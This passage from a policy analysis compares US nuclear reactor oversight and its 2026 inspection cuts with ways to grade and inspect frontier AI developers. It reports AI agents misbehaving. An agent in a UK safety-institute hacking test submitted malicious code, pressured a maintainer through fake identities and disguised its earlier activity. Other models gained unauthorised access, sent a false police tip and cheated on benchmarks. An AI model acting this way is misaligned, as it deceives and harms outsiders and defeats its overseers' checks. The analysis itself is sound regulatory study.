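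Perry in Ohio and Monticello in Minnesota were due for Column 4 because a cornerstone had stayed degraded for too long. Managers found no sign of wider problems at either plant and chose a lighter response. Pilgrim reached Column 4 for the same reason, and inspectors did find wider problems there. The "repetitive degraded cornerstone" rule, which the NRC dropped in 2026, therefore called for too strong a response at two plants and the right one at Pilgrim. Managers could correct the excessive responses with a public memorandum, but without the rule they have to identify plants like Pilgrim themselves.

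The list of deviations has no entry after February 2015, although the NRC last updated the page in March 2021. The rules may have come to fit the plants better, or managers may have become less willing to ask for deviations. The steady additions to the rules support the first explanation. The second is hard to test because managers don't write a memorandum when they decide not to ask.

### The trends behind the 2026 cuts

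King's staff based the case for less inspection on three measures that have improved since 2000.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident sequence precursors, meaning events or equipment faults that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage | Down about 60 per cent over 25 years |
| Unplanned and other scrams across the fleet | Yearly average since 2020 about half that of the first five years |
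| Findings worse than Green | Yearly average since 2015 about 70 per cent below that of 2000–2014 |

Precursors are the best evidence of the three, because the NRC's criteria for them have stayed fairly constant and they measure risk directly. The scram count is the hardest to dispute, though it rose slightly towards the end of the data, which run to 2024. The fall in findings is the least reliable evidence. King attributes part of it to a reassessment of the thresholds for security findings, and much of the rest to plant modifications that made an equipment failure less dangerous.

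For that last explanation, Weaver points to the portable pumps and generators that licensees bought after Fukushima, which give operators another way to cool the fuel. The 30-day generator fault, for example, added 4.9 accidents per million years and was White. If the portable equipment would prevent five out of six of those accidents, the same fault adds 0.8 and is Green. The plant is safer, but its staff made the same mistake and the fault lasted just as long. Fewer White findings therefore don't show that licensees maintain their equipment better.

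The closure of several badly rated plants did little to improve the figures. The thirteen reactors that closed in this period had an average column of 1.37 in Beyond Nuclear's table, against 1.20 for the others, but removing them lowers the average for the whole group only from 1.22 to 1.20. King's staff also found essentially the same trends when they counted per operating reactor.

The improvement is real, then, at least for scrams and precursors. The NRC's public fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, calls the evidence for it "long-term" and "clear". But the improvement does not by itself show that the plants will stay as safe with much less inspection. King's paper concedes that nobody can derive from the trends exactly how many inspection hours the NRC needs.

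There are three good reasons to think that inspection isn't the main cause of the improvement. American plants ran just over 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and were beginning to exceed 90 per cent by 2000, as Longstreth and colleagues note, so much of the progress came under the system that the Reactor Oversight Process replaced. Licensees also lose revenue whenever a reactor scrams, so they would try to prevent scrams even without inspectors. And the baseline inspection programme had shrunk by about a sixth from its peak before 2026, apparently without harm.

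None of these reasons fully justifies the cuts. The fall from the peak was gradual and took more than a decade, while the new programme removes about two-fifths of the remaining hours at once. The financial motive is also weaker for equipment needed only in an accident. A design error in a standby pump costs the licensee nothing until the pump is needed. Inspectors look for this kind of fault in engineering inspections, which the Commissioners cut the most.

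Recent figures show that the number of findings can depend strongly on the amount of inspection. The regional counts in the NRC's status report add up to 480 Green findings in 2024 and 293 in 2025, a fall of 39 per cent. From July 2025 inspectors aimed for the minimum number of samples, and a government shutdown that autumn prevented them from completing some inspections. Plants are unlikely to have improved that much in one year, and the new more-than-minor test cannot have caused the fall because it took effect only in May 2026.

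### What the industry and the critics say

The industry complains that oversight has cost too much for what it finds. In a 1981 survey, plant operators said that constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. The NRC's inspector general made a similar criticism in 1997, faulting the agency for responding to a scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut with strict enforcement of every rule, which drew attention to matters of little importance to safety.

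The same argument came up again in 2025. King reports that the six-person engineering inspections burdened both sides and found about as much as the inspections they had replaced. The narrower engineering inspections often re-examined what earlier teams had covered, so each repeat was less useful.

The direct saving is fairly small, however. Licensees pay the NRC by the hour for inspection, and Longstreth and colleagues put the ordinary rate at more than twice $148, or about $300. If the new programme cuts around 860 inspection hours a year at each site, the licensee saves roughly $260,000 a year in fees per site. A plant on the old Watch List could lose $250 million or more in a long shutdown. On those figures, the cuts would cancel that saving if they raised the yearly chance of such a shutdown by about a tenth of a percentage point.

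This estimate leaves out the time inspectors spend preparing and the time the licensee's staff spend collecting documents and answering questions. Even if including that time made the saving four times as large, the break-even point would be only about 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of a rare shutdown, so neither side can prove its case this way. But the estimate does show that an inspection needs to lower that chance only slightly to pay for itself.

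The industry has never wanted to abolish the process. After 25 years, the Nuclear Energy Institute praised its "openness, predictability and objectivity". Lochbaum, one of the agency's best-known critics, called it the second best thing the NRC had done in four decades. He notes that more than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year to fix safety problems while SALP was in use, compared with two in the first 16 years of the process that replaced it.

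Lochbaum recognises two possible explanations for this difference: the NRC might have been less willing to keep plants shut under the new process, or the process might have exposed problems before they piled up. He leans towards the second because the NRC now rates plants every quarter and has to respond when a colour changes. Arkansas and Pilgrim fit this explanation fairly well, since both kept their licences and worked through their problems under close oversight, although this still came years after the trouble began.

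Congress's auditors reached a similar judgement in 2006, finding that the process had improved oversight but that the NRC had been slow to get better at noticing early signs of a plant in decline. In a 2013 report on differences between regions, they also questioned whether the agency judged small problems consistently. The NRC responded in 2026 by ceasing to record many of those problems, which addresses the inconsistency but does not improve early warning.

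### Concerns about the NRC's independence

The cuts came while the White House was pressing the NRC to change. In Executive Order 14300, issued before the NRC's staff had completed their review of the inspection programme, the White House accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and told it to reduce burdens in the oversight process. After that instruction, the staff were unlikely to conclude that the existing burden was about right. The first advantage of the cuts that King's staff listed was that they met the aims of the order and of the ADVANCE Act.

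The Union of Concerned Scientists went further after the April 2026 vote on security exercises, accusing the administration of interfering with the NRC's ability to set safety standards independently. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the industry had pushed for years to replace NRC-led exercises with its own. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour reform, report related worries in Congress. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a supporter of nuclear power, objected to the dismissal of Commissioner Christopher Hanson and to the agency's hosting of staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body. Senator Shelley Moore Capito replied that the order complemented the ADVANCE Act by setting clear deadlines.

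The voting record is inconclusive. Crowell and Marzano publicly dissented on important points, and the Commission kept a version of the problem-resolution team, which its staff had wanted to abolish. In 2024, before the President issued the order, a bipartisan majority in Congress had also asked for a more efficient process. But the Commission went further than its staff advised on engineering inspections and security exercises, both times in the direction the order favoured.

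In 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the agency's decision to let Davis-Besse delay an inspection of its reactor vessel. Reducing costs has since become official policy. Longstreth and colleagues warn that sweeping change could damage public confidence in the regulator, and with it the political support the industry needs for new reactors. They recommend narrow adjustments instead.

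### The 2028 review and the power to restore inspections

King's staff plan to finish a review of the revised programme by December 2028. The Commission has given the staff authority to adjust the process in the meantime. Weaver noted that they could use it to readjust the inspection programme if safety performance declined significantly, but gave no figure for a significant decline.

In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 18 September, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked which performance thresholds would lead the NRC to restore a requirement that it had weakened or removed under the executive order. They also asked for the baseline data the NRC would use to measure changes in safety, and for all the formal objections from its staff. They wanted answers within 15 days.

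The request for thresholds is sensible because a decline will be hard to recognise. The NRC issued six White findings in 2025. If that is the normal rate, it should expect about 15 in the two and a half years between July 2026 and December 2028. If the plants get worse and the true rate rises by half, the expected number is 22 or 23. But without any change in the true rate, chance would still produce 22 or more about once in 20 such periods. A reviewer who wanted stronger evidence than that would miss the decline about half the time. These estimates also assume that inspectors still find the same share of serious faults, which is the point in doubt.

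Scrams and precursors are more useful for the review because they depend less on inspectors, though some precursors are discovered only when somebody finds broken equipment. The NRC could improve the review by choosing in advance which measures it will use and how much each would have to rise before it restored inspections. It already uses fixed thresholds to determine its response to a licensee.

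The agency has meanwhile done less of its usual self-assessment. It suspended the annual report on the process to the Commissioners and the senior managers' yearly review meeting for 2024 and 2025 because the ADVANCE Act already required similar work, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). The staff still graded themselves on 17 measures for 2025. Twelve were Green, two Yellow and three Red, including the completion of baseline inspections. Aird blames the government shutdown for the Red grades and expects them to return to Green in 2026. One of the Yellow grades was instead due to seven resident inspectors' offices falling below 90 per cent of their planned staffing.

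Staffing may limit the NRC's ability to restore inspections more than any rule does. Across the whole agency, 357 people left and 72 joined between October 2025 and June 2026. King expected the revision to reduce the number of regional inspectors in particular, and the Commission wants many of those who remain to move into licensing. New inspectors take a long time to train, so if the 2028 review finds that the cuts went too far, the agency could formally reverse them well before it had enough people to carry out the inspections.

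## Measuring how serious a finding at an AI developer is

NRC staff can respond more strongly to a Yellow finding than to a White one because they have a way of telling which is worse. For most reactor faults, they estimate the added core damage frequency. The main objection to overseeing frontier AI developers in the same way is that they have no equivalent. The objection has three premises:

1. The NRC can grade unlike faults consistently because it converts them into one unit, core damage frequency.
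2. AI has no agreed unit of this kind.
3. Without such a unit, careful graders will disagree about the same finding, so any response tied to their grades will be arbitrary.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the four industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

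### Grading without core damage frequency

The first premise is only partly true, because the NRC grades findings in four of its seven cornerstones without core damage frequency: emergency preparedness, security, occupational radiation safety and public radiation safety. For example, a worker's dose within the legal limit is Green, and a dose more than five times the limit is Red. Two inspectors with the same dose record will reach the same colour because they use the same table. The same colour does not mean the same risk in every cornerstone.

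A defender of the objection can reply that these rules still deal with a known hazard. Scientists have studied the effects of radiation on the body for decades, and the emergency planning standards address accidents that engineers understand fairly well. A regulator can set a sensible limit only if it knows roughly what happens beyond it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much harm follows if an AI developer fails to monitor its models for a month.

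This reply is sound, but it changes the objection. Grades are inconsistent when careful graders disagree, and inaccurate when graders agree on a level that doesn't match the danger. A precise written rule can make grades consistent even if nobody understands the hazard well, so the third premise, which is about consistency, is too strong. Accuracy is the more serious difficulty for AI because it requires knowledge of the hazard.

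Under the emergency preparedness rules, NRC inspectors assume that an accident has happened. A grader at an AI developer could likewise assume that somebody is trying to misuse a model, or that the model is attempting something its developer has forbidden, and ask whether the safeguards would have worked. The grader would then avoid the hardest estimate, which is how often such attempts occur. The drawback is that a likely danger and a far-fetched one would get the same grade.

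### Why reactor risk models are hard to copy

The second premise is much stronger. Analysts can add up very different accident sequences in a reactor risk model because nearly all of them end in damage to the fuel. AI harms have no such common end state. An AI model might help someone make a pathogen, break into a hospital's computers or send the police a false lead, and adding these together requires deciding how bad each is compared with the others.

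*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that experts disagree about its risks, and that its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a reason to study the reactor system, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers.

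Reactor designs change slowly, so analysts can use decades of records on the same kinds of pump and valve. The NRC's performance index for safety systems covers 12 quarters of data. AI models are replaced sooner than that. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 in November, less than four months later. A three-year record would mix several generations of models, and the newest would have the shortest history.

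People who misuse AI also change their methods when one fails, so their success rate last year may be a poor guide to this year's. Reactor equipment doesn't adapt to get past its safeguards. The NRC deals with deliberate attacks in a separate cornerstone, where it grades a site's defences against a specified kind of attack.

AI agents, models that carry out many steps of a task on their own, can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

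Suppose a developer has four agents check the same work, and that Vaid's shares can be treated as probabilities. If each agent has a 2 per cent chance of cheating and they fail independently, all four cheat about once in six million cases. If the first has a 2 per cent chance and, when it cheats, each of the others has a 44 per cent chance, all four cheat about once in 590 cases. Reactor analysts face the same problem when one bad procedure disables two pumps, but they have far more experience of how often that happens.

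### Two incidents from July 2026

Two real cases help show what the candidate measures can and can't do. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to come up with example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case.

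Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, closer to three months than the two months some accounts give. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The other case began on 25 July, during an AISI test of models' hacking ability. Agents had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs.

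In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI (2026) found no resulting real-world harm but still called the episode "a serious incident".

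### Risk models for accidents and misuse

An analyst who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI would treat the agent's attack as the initiating event and draw a branch for each protection. AISI's figures give a frequency for the first step, because Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs. With 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. That range assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents used them.

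The next branch is whether the maintainer accepts the code. The maintainer refused it in the case that matters most here, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single refusal is compatible with any acceptance rate up to 95 per cent. The result also applies only to a test with the filters off and the internet on. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The method can still help a developer find weak points before anyone can quantify them. Kierans and colleagues cite earlier research in which established hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices revealed hazards in AI systems, although developers also needed to keep monitoring the systems after release.

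A risk model of deliberate misuse multiplies several estimates. For a biological attack, these might be the number of people who try each year, the chance that they get past an AI model's safeguards, the chance that the AI model's help makes the difference, and the chance that the attack then works. The safeguards are the easiest part to test. The security company Gray Swan attacks AI models with prompts designed to make them help with biological weapons, and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

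An attacker can keep trying, so those rates don't translate directly into risk. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 of them has a 77 per cent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once, and a 96 per cent chance with Neon's. Neon's safeguards are more than twice as likely to fail on a single attempt, but only about 1.25 times as likely to fail at least once in 50. How much a weakened safeguard matters therefore depends on how persistent the attackers are.

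Nobody can test the other three estimates safely, so they depend mainly on expert judgement. If each of the four is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction, which makes the top of the range about 81 times the bottom. The NRC's White and Yellow ranges each cover a factor of ten, so the same finding could easily be rated either colour, or neither.

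Uncertainty of this size matters less when a grader only compares two faults in the same model. If a fault doubles the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, it doubles the risk whatever the other three numbers are, as long as the fault doesn't affect them. A grader could rank biological safeguard failures this way, but couldn't tell whether one was worse than a failure of cyber safeguards, because that depends on the other three numbers.

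A developer could also adjust a risk model to suit itself. Halving each of the four estimates reduces the result sixteenfold, which is more than one colour on the NRC's scale. Each change might look reasonable on its own. A developer could get a similar effect by leaving out a sequence of events that would raise the result. The NRC limits this problem by using its own model of each plant.

### Capability thresholds

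Developers already use a simpler measure. Their safety frameworks set levels of dangerous ability, and a model that reaches a level needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests for "High" and "Critical" capability in biology, Critical capability in cybersecurity, and High capability in AI self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder threshold. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

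These thresholds measure how much harm a model could do or enable if its safeguards failed, not whether the developer has done anything wrong. A developer can protect a Critical model well or a weaker one carelessly. A capability level is therefore a poor grade for a finding, but it could be a useful weight. The NRC's index for safety systems counts an hour without a generator more heavily at a plant with little backup power. In the same way, a week without monitoring could count for more if the model is at the Critical level than if it is below High. A grader would still have to decide how much more, because the levels are only ranks and don't show how much more dangerous Critical is than High.

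The main way to manipulate a capability threshold is to test badly. A developer that gives a model poor tools or too little time may underestimate what the model can do. In July, AISI turned off the filters and allowed internet access to avoid that error, which also made the incident possible. A developer that sets its own levels can also redefine them when a model gets close. A count of arithmetic operations is easier to verify, but a developer can stay just below the threshold, so the European Commission can also designate a model by decision.

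### Incident severity scales

A regulator could instead grade what has gone wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, already grades them on a four-level scale. An AI classifier assigned the levels, and the complaints are unverified.

| Level | Meaning | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 40.7% |
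| Minor | Recoverable loss | 38.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 3.4% |

The classifier gave no usable rating to the remaining 0.7 per cent.

A scale like this is easy to apply to a deleted file or a broken website but works badly for near misses. The Philadelphia tip did no known damage and would probably be rated negligible. The attack on the software project might be rated negligible or minor, because the maintainer refused the code. Most people would regard the attack as much worse than that, so a scale based only on actual harm leaves out what makes it serious. The NRC has the same problem with workers' radiation doses, where a near miss can now be rated no worse than Green.

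A harm scale also rewards a developer for not looking for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three. Anthropic found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A developer that had stopped after the first scan would have reported three incidents instead of four without being any safer.

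In a more basic criticism, the law firm Lowenstein suggests treating three events in the summer of 2026 as distinct failures that need different remedies, rather than as the steps of rising severity that commentators often described. This is a good reason to record the type of failure alongside the grade, but a regulator with limited staff still needs the grade to decide which failure to deal with first.

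### How often models misbehave

Rates of misbehaviour in standard tests are the closest measures to the NRC's performance indicators. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks. One measures "reward hacking", which means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheats.

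*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, which requires an agent to free up space in shared file storage, one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

A difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. If a regulator set a White threshold at 5 per cent, the model's true score could be on either side of it.

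The NRC set its White thresholds so that about 95 per cent of plants would be Green, a method that would work badly for AI models. Gray Swan tested 20 models, so only the worst could be White, and the second worst, xAI's Grok 4.7, would be Green despite cheating in 50.9 per cent of runs. The method made sense for nuclear plants because the NRC thought most of them were already safe enough, but nobody has established that for AI models.

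Results also vary greatly with the test and the way researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that the security company Dreadnode gave 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1 per cent of passes, or 15.4 per cent of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 per cent with an earlier figure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a hacking benchmark. The 15.4 per cent is the fairer comparison, and it is still about 50 times as high as NIST's figure.

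That gap may come partly from the models and partly from how hard each group looked. NIST describes its numbers as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. An indicator of this kind needs a fixed test and a fixed detector, or a better detector will make behaviour appear to get worse.

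The wording of the instructions also affects the result. When Dreadnode's researchers added strict rules and warned of automatic failure, the models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. A developer free to choose the instructions could report the lower number. It could also train a model on similar scenarios until the model behaved well in the test but no better elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make this harder. The company pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, as Faisal notes, so a regulator would want to check its results.

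A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats, but not how much damage the cheating does. AISI's July study of five models found rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent, according to a Chinese press report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI warned that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate. Days after the study came out, the newer Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's other test. The two tests measured different things, but the contrast suggests that a new model should not be judged by an earlier one's score.

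A regulator could still use these rates as a separate signal that something may be wrong, much as the NRC uses its count of scrams, but couldn't use them to determine how serious a particular failing was.

### An illustrative severity scale

The available measures allow an ordinal scale, which ranks findings without measuring the distance between them. The scale below, invented for illustration, ranks findings by both the harm that could realistically have followed and the protection that remained.

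| Level | What the failing could have led to |
|---|---|
| 1 | No harm to anyone outside the developer |
| 2 | Limited harm that is easy to reverse |
| 3 | Serious harm, but a dependable protection stood in the way |
| 4 | Serious harm, with no dependable protection in the way; or serious harm that actually happened |

Before rating how serious a finding is, graders have to separate the deficiency from its result, as NRC inspectors do. In the Philadelphia case, the deficiency might be that Anthropic let a model perform invented tasks on live websites without blocking it from submitting forms.

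One careful grader might put this at Level 2 because police forces expect false tips, somebody checks a tip before acting on it, and deleting one is easy. Another might choose Level 3 because a false lead in a murder case could waste months or throw suspicion on an innocent person, and only the screening of tips prevented that. The two graders agree on the facts but disagree about the worst realistic outcome.

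The graders might also disagree about the 81-day delay. The NRC multiplies a fault's added risk by the time it lasted, so the second grader might want a higher level for the delay. The first could answer that a tip in a spam folder does no more harm as time passes. Both have a point. The delay did little to make the tip more dangerous, but it suggests that Anthropic couldn't reliably see what its models were submitting to outsiders. That weakness could have hidden something worse, so a grader should probably assess it separately from the tip.

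For the AISI case, both graders would accept that malicious code in public software could cause serious harm, but they would disagree about how strong the protection was. Reviewing code before accepting it is standard practice, and the maintainer's review stopped the attack, which supports Level 3. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A grader who gave that more weight would choose Level 4.

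| Case | Lower grade | Higher grade | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | 2 | 3 | Whether serious harm was realistic |
| Attack on the software project | 3 | 4 | Whether a maintainer's review is a dependable protection |

Each grader rates the attack one level above the tip. But if the stricter grader assessed the tip and the more lenient one assessed the attack, both would be rated Level 3. The NRC's regions had a similar problem with minor findings before 2015.

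It is also unclear whether the attack would count as a finding against Anthropic or against AISI. AISI chose to switch off the filters and leave internet access on, and some of its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Anthropic could argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen what would happen in a test it didn't run, which would mean there was no deficiency under the NRC's definition. But AISI left out an instruction to avoid deceiving people because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed one. A developer that claims to have trained a model this way is responsible for whether the training works.

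Another possible excuse is that the agent seemed to believe its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rule that graders ignore what the model seemed to believe would follow that advice and remove one source of disagreement.

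Other rules could settle the remaining disputes. For example, a regulator could decide that review by an outsider who doesn't know about the danger never counts as a dependable protection. Every grader would then rate the attack Level 4. The NRC makes its radiation grades consistent in this way, so the third premise of the objection is wrong. But the regulator would have little evidence that this rule is the right one, or that a Level 4 finding is as dangerous for software attacks as for biological safeguards.

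An ordinal scale also gives no basis for adding findings together, because it doesn't specify how many Level 2 findings are as bad as one Level 3. This matters less for a regulator copying the NRC, because the Action Matrix no longer adds up White inputs.

A regulator could test whether graders agree before it attaches any consequences to the grades. It could have several graders separately rate the same past incidents, including the four that Anthropic assessed in September, and count how often they choose the same level. Before it launched the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC tested its indicators on plants it had already rated.

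## Designing inspection and escalation for AI developers

Even if a regulator can only rank findings, it can decide in advance how to respond to each rank. It would also need legal power to inspect, inspectors, and a way to make developers act on the results. As of December 2026, several laws and promises provide some of this, but none covers the whole sequence from inspection to response.

### The laws and commitments that exist

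California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have stricter duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If one of these developers breaks its own framework, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a summary written in January. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

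New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires developers to write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show that it complies another way. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

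The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

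| Step in a graded system | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | No routine inspection | Outside evaluators test new models, and the Commission can request access | An auditor that the developer hires |
| Reporting | Serious incidents, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents | Staff and auditors report to a board committee |
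| Grading | Only through the size of a fine | None | None |
| Fixed response to each grade | None | None | None |
| Way back to normal | None | A final incident report with the root cause and corrective measures | The board committee ensures that the company fixes problems |

RAISE covers much the same steps as SB 53. The main gap in all four is therefore in the middle of the sequence, where the NRC has its significance determination process and Action Matrix.

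### Four proposals for going further

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues for supervision of the kind banks receive. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff and attend meetings. They would use their judgement to choose a response, from informal guidance to delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. Wills argues that fixed rules would soon be out of date and that supervisors would build expertise by watching developers closely. The risks include arbitrary decisions, officials who become too deferential to the industry, and uncertainty for companies. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore limits supervision to cases where no other kind of regulation would work.

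*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would rely on private auditors with access to confidential information. It defines four assurance levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how serious its findings are. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in the proposal.

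*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government examiners do the inspections at first. Private firms might later help check whether a developer follows its own framework, but the government would always decide whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. The rules would cover developers that have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

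OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes yearly outside audits and, once the government has the expertise, a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would do the evaluations and could recommend safeguards but not block a release. Federal law would override state laws on the same risks, which would make the rules simpler for developers but remove state requirements without giving CAISI a veto.

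None of these proposals has a table like the Action Matrix, with a fixed response for each grade of finding. Wills prefers discretion, and Brundage and colleagues grade the audit. ARI's proposal comes closest because it would require each framework to state in advance which test results will trigger safeguards or a halt. Those triggers depend mainly on what a model can do, whereas the NRC's depend mostly on how badly the licensee has failed.

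### Finance, liability and plain rules as alternatives

Three of the four proposals borrow more from finance than from nuclear power. Wills traces supervision to banking. ARI bases its examination teams on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, and bases its disclosure rules on the filings companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission. ARI also wants auditors to answer to a body like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies, as do Brundage and colleagues.

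This preference makes sense partly because an NRC resident learns a lot by walking around a plant, whereas most of the evidence at an AI developer is in logs, test results and messages. An inspector there needs access to computer systems more than a desk on site. Trouble can also develop within days at a bank or an AI developer. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work.

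But finance doesn't solve the measurement problem either, since bank losses are monetary and many AI harms aren't. The reactor example has a narrower use, showing what happens when a regulator ties its response to a grade and publishes both.

One could argue for liability instead of inspection. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions, and it knows its own models better than any inspector. Courts would assess actual damage, so no official would have to guess the severity of harm that might have happened. Liability works best for harm that is common, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for. It works badly for near misses, because a developer owes little or nothing for a failed attack, and for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Wills doubts that liability can deal with risks on that scale. ARI and OpenAI would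 both keep liability alongside regulation.

Plain rules are a stronger alternative. A legislature could require, for example, that no AI agent with internet access run without working monitoring, and set a fine for each day of violation. Inspectors would only have to establish whether the monitoring was working. Developers would know what to do, and the regulator would spend less time arguing about severity. But a rule can miss a new danger or stay in force after it stops being useful. It also treats an hour's lapse in a harmless test much like one in a hospital's network, unless the rule-writers foresaw the difference. A regulator could use plain rules for controls that everyone agrees are necessary, and reserve grading for failings that vary a lot in seriousness.

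### Legal authority

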